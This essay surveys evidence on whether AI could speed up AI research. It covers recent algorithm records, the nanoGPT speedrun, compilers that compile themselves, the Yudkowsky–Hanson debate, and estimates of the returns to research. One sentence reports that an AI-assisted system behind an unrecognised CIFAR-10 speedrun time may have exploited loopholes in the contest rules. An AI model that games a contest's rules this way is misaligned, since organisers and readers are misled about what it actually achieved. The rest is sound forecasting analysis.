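The matrix multiplication series was out of date within days, when Dupont and colleagues announced the August record. By October an OpenAI model had lowered the exponent to 9/4, a drop about fifty times as large as all the improvements between 2010 and the note combined. The series had looked flat until just before its largest change in decades, so a flat line is weak evidence about future progress. The exponent can't fall further, because in November OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4, in a result checked in Lean.

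The nanoGPT record has also fallen sharply. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI research system from Recursive_SI had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3% reduction. By late October it was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then described a method that took 6.7 seconds. It gives the model hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens.

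Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined, and the recorded times support that. The earlier records in Brunborg's list add up to a 5.4-fold speedup, from 214.2 to 39.9 seconds, and the new method is 6 times faster again. Progress has been faster since August, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI. Brunborg presents the record as personal work, and contestants don't always disclose help from AI. Cunningham and Rush had already suggested that undisclosed AI help might explain the contest's steady progress since September 2025.

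The contest uses a single target loss, so the 6.7-second record doesn't show whether the gain would grow or shrink with larger models. N-gram hints might help small models most, because large ones can learn more of those patterns by themselves.

The note mentions a claimed CIFAR-10 speedrun time of 1.828 seconds from a system that used Claude Fable. The organizers had not recognized the time, and the system may have exploited loopholes in the rules.

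### Why public records might not speed up

Cunningham and Rush suggest several reasons why AI might have affected some kinds of discovery more than others. People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws than on searches for faster algorithms. Compared with people, language models may also be worse at optimization than at other tasks. Finally, some of the data may be too poor to show a change.

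Tests on nanoGPT give some support to the idea that current agents run out of improvements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup. In METR's tests, agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. When METR reran the final programs, it found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while those from the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were real.

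Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger test that gave models more time, with 153 unassisted runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Working back from the reported figures gives a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in a run of 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%.

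Prime Intellect found that the agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed new records set by people to keep improving. Most past results in rewriting code fit this pattern. The exceptions are the new algorithms for matrix multiplication and satisfiability, which came from newer models working on mathematical problems.

Google and OpenAI have announced some savings, but public records would also miss any gains that AI companies keep private. Anthropic limits how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models, so contestants may not have access to the abilities the company's own researchers use.

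## What does the record imply for AI that speeds up AI research?

Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile themselves. Suppose a compiler takes 60 seconds to compile its own source code because it was built with an older tool that doesn't optimize. It produces a new copy that applies the same rules but runs faster. At the 3.3-fold average speedup that Scott measured for programs of this kind, the new copy would compile the source in about 18 seconds. Compiling the source again with the new copy gives no further speedup, because applying the same rules to the same code produces an identical copy. Developers test for this. The standard build of gcc compiles gcc three times and reports an error if the second and third results differ.

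A software feedback loop, in which AI improves the software behind AI and the improved AI then does more of the same work, requires more than this. The compiler example entered the discussion of these loops in late 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a self-improving AI could suddenly leap ahead. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, used the compiler as an example of self-improvement that leads to no further improvement. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, so when it optimizes itself, it applies its rules faster but gains no new ones.

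A compiler that always runs out of time to search its possible optimizations gains slightly more than others from optimizing itself, because a faster copy can search more of them. Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and that extra searching is always equally productive. The faster copy then searches 20% more, which raises the total gain to 24%. The next pass raises it to 24.8%, and it never exceeds 25%, because each pass adds only a fifth as much as the one before.

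Yudkowsky called the assumption of equally productive searching unrealistic, and it is far too optimistic for superoptimizers. Their searches grow exponentially with code length, so running 20% faster would hardly help them search longer sequences.

### Improving the ability to improve

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to a real feedback loop. It solved problems with rules of thumb, and some of those rules created or changed others. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. EURISKO became champion at the war game Traveller, but its changes eventually stopped leading to further changes, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

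In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared the self-optimizing compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the interest. That raises the person's income once, to $100,500 a year. If someone instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the fund grows by 4% a year and reaches about $710,000 after 50 years. The compiler can't reinvest its gain, because running faster gives it no new optimizations to apply. An AI that got better at finding improvements could use each one to find the next.

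Yudkowsky suggested telling the two situations apart by adding something from outside and seeing whether progress speeds up. If Intel's engineers received sealed computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, chips would double in power every 17 months instead of every 18, because the engineers' computers weren't what limited their work. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that chip design depends heavily on simulation. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, chips 64 times faster would make their research 64 times faster. After the first doubling in 18 months, the next would take 9 months, then 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky did not consider this realistic, and physical limits would end it, but it shows how strong a feedback loop could be.

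Hanson doubted that improvements to a mind were so special. Many earlier innovations had also widened the range of things people could change and made further growth easier, yet the rate of growth had very rarely changed. In reply to *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson noted that "recursive" could mean that growth accelerates, in which case it is an open question which AI systems would be recursive. It could also mean a loop in which several factors reinforce each other, but such loops don't always accelerate growth. Hanson also objected that the model left out features of even the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that most AI systems would not take off, and that a loop could stall for a very long time if its output stopped growing.

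In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the disagreement as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking. The paper borrows the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction would have died out if k had been below 1.

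The paper gives arguments for different values of k. It could be far below 1 if most problems, like a superoptimizer's search, require exponentially more work for each step forward. The return on w units of work is then log(w). For w = 1,000 this is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), reinvesting it raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Judging by the steady growth of the world economy, k could instead be slightly above 1. Yudkowsky roughly attributes this view to Hanson. The argument for a much larger k is that people have never been able to speed up their own neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms, while an AI could do the equivalent.

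### When one improvement pays for the next

Later work replaced k with quantities that researchers can try to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it can do with a given amount of computing, and let E be the research input. Then

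growth rate of A = θ · E^λ / A^β

where θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A then doubles E, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

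r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research input doubles.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ = 1. With r = 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the tenth takes about three and a half months. With r = 0.8, each takes 19% more time, and the tenth takes 57 months. Progress can still be fast with r below 1 if the number of chips also grows. With r = 0.8 and twice as many chips every year, efficiency in this model would eventually double four times a year.

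This condition doesn't include the input size n, which separates constant-factor from asymptotic speedups. A long series of constant-factor gains can accelerate research, while a single asymptotic gain may do so only once.

AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Ten savings of that size would leave 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of the original time. If the first round of research takes 100 days and each saving shortens the next round in proportion, ten rounds take 956 days instead of 1,000. This effect is weak, but if researchers could keep finding 1% savings forever with no extra work, the rounds would keep getting shorter, and infinitely many would fit into 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If each saving instead takes 2% more work to find than the last, the rounds get longer, and the hundredth takes 263 days. The difficulty of finding the next saving therefore matters more than the size of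 the current one. The rounds stay the same length if the work grows by about 1% per round, which corresponds to r = 1.

A fixed ceiling on speed ends the acceleration even when the early gains are large. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a GPU kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, so it can become at most twice as fast. Suppose each round of optimization closes half of the remaining gap, and research speeds up along with the kernel. The first round takes 100 days and makes both 50% faster. The second takes 67 days and adds 17%, the third takes 57 days and adds 7%, and the fourth takes 53 days and adds 3%. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt.

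Gains that grow with scale seem more promising, but they depend on having more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until T also grows. If T then rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold. A loop that runs on a fixed number of chips can't get these gains. Past progress in AI training included many of them, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

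### Estimates of r

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each change adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

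For computer vision, satisfiability solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning, Epoch AI's only data were the average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing in each field. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but not significantly. By comparison, estimates of r for the whole US economy are about 0.3.

Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. A feedback loop depends on AI that takes less computing to run, because the same hardware can then run more AI researchers. The computer-vision figure measures the computing needed to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures the experience a model needs. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r at about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, but found serious problems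 with the data on research input and output.

The research group Forethought tried to correct for such differences in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training computer-vision models | 1.4 |
| Count better abilities as well as lower costs | 2.8 |
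| Include improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in computing for experiments | 3 |
| Allow for no growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns that worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth step adjusts for gains that grow with scale. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed, which excludes gains that appear only at larger scales. Forethought therefore multiplied r by 9/16.

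Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6 and simulated an AI company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but Forethought's median estimate is that software would at first improve only eight times faster, because parallel researchers duplicate work and experiments still need computing power. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on r.

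The simulation also limits how much software can improve. Forethought guessed that training such an AI might take 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and that software could eventually learn far more efficiently than the brain. Allowing for uncertainty in both guesses, it set the limit at a gain of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times. As software approaches this limit, r falls steadily to zero. In the median case, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, measured in orders of magnitude.

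Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that such a loop would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. It calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Do experiments limit research?

If AI researchers become plentiful but the number of chips stays the same, they may have to wait for experiments. Whether this stops the feedback loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, and the amount of thinking rises a hundredfold while computing stays fixed. Research output would then rise 35-fold if σ = 2.58 and tenfold if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, it would not quite double, no matter how much more thinking was added.

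Whitfill and Wu (2025) find in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is essentially r > 1 again. If σ is below 1, a loop on fixed hardware can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

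Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing per employee, computing and employees are good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58.

A second version counted experiments instead of computing. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest AI model, its cost rises with each new generation, even as chips get cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative σ is meaningless here, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

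The data can't settle which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that differs greatly from the one-third figure, in which 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

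Forethought assumed σ = 1, which lies between the two results. If the true value is close to zero, its simulated acceleration wouldn't happen.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past data, doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is roughly 1, those points would have to double research output to produce the next doubling of efficiency, which is about 15% more research output per point.

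The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, but reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

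The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from employees' own estimates. But an average over the whole period would not show a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The comparison also stops at Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken.

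Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all) from its efficiency (how much it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

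The limit on efficiency resembles Amdahl's law but is less strict. If AI did 90% of the tasks instantly and people did the rest, the speedup under Amdahl's law would be at most tenfold. Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of each task is fixed. If researchers can partly make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another, the limit is higher, about 370-fold with Tadepalli's central value for this substitution.

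Tadepalli estimated efficiency mainly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with estimates for training. By this measure, efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives r = 1.07, just above the threshold.

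For capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli then simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges of inputs only reflect the spread of published evidence. The most important unknown was the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth accelerated, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli left computing for training and experiments out of the model, so the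 results don't resolve the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

The forecasts rely on different types of gain:

| Work | Central estimate of r | Gain assumed | Ceiling on gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess | 0.83 | Less computing for the same playing strength | None |
| Forethought | 1.2 | Cheaper training and more capable models | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times |
| Whitfill and Wu | Not estimated | Better algorithms, with limited experiments | None |
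| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1 | Less computing to train a model of the same ability | None in the calculation |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | Cheaper work on the same tasks, plus new tasks | None |

Constant-factor speedups would be enough for each of these forecasts, even without asymptotic speedups, as long as researchers kept finding new ones quickly enough.

### The case for scepticism

Sceptics can still draw good arguments from the history of automated optimization. Compilers and superoptimizers have mostly produced constant-factor gains with low upper limits, and Amdahl's law reduces the benefit further in large systems, where the optimized code accounts for only part of the running time. Most of the asymptotic speedups from autumn 2026 are galactic, meaning they appear only on inputs too large to arise in practice, so they free no computing power for research.

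AI also seems to run out of improvements on a given problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model that compares AI research to picking apples, where an AI can reach only those below a certain height. It picks those quickly, and further spending then gains little. The AI agents that stopped making progress in the nanoGPT contest fit this model.

Public records give similar reason for doubt. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model using very little computing power had beaten the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR researchers write that they would have expected such methods to speed up progress on long-running optimization problems, and they find it somewhat puzzling that they see no sign of this.

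Together these points are strong evidence that AI could not keep accelerating research by only tuning existing code. Suppose AI made every program in a company as fast as its present method allows, and each program then ran three times as fast. Research would become at most three times faster, and the gains would then stop, as with the kernel that could only double its speed.

### What running time leaves out

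The same history is much weaker evidence about r, because an optimizer, even a compiler that compiles itself, has to preserve a program's output and can reduce only the resources the program uses. AI researchers can also change the output. For example, removing duplicated text from training data, which Tadepalli gives as an example of an easy early gain, doesn't make any step of training faster, but it produces a better model for the same amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress in AI is really progress in data. No compiler could have made such improvements, so we can't tell from the history of compilers how many are left.

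Forethought's estimate depends heavily on this difference. Its second step doubled r because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper. Without that doubling, the other adjustments would leave r at about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down. The doubling is uncertain because it rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

Constant factors can also multiply into very large gains. The 700-fold reduction in nanoGPT training time since 2019, for example, came from many separate changes. Twenty gains of 40% each would multiply to more than 700-fold. But gains multiply fully only if they don't overlap, and the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested partly did. The quantity r is meant to measure how many constant factors remain to be found and how much work each one takes.

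The 2026 algorithms for matrix multiplication and satisfiability are also relevant because they came from general models, which can write code and run experiments too. Compilers and AlphaDev work only on programs, and a compiler that gets better at using vector instructions doesn't get better at anything else. EURISKO stopped because its simple rules no longer led to new ideas, whereas these models found methods that specialists had missed for decades. Finding a galactic algorithm is evidence that a system can do original research, even though the algorithm itself doesn't make AI research faster.

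It is less clear how far that ability extends. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in areas where results are easy to check, such as mathematics, coding and optimizing algorithms, without accelerating elsewhere. The 2026 results are all easy to check.

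In Tadepalli's terms, the discoveries are progress in capability, because AI did work that only people could do before. None of the galactic algorithms lets AI do the same work with less computing, which would be progress in efficiency. Yet in Tadepalli's simulations, the return to efficiency was lower than the return to capability 80% of the time.
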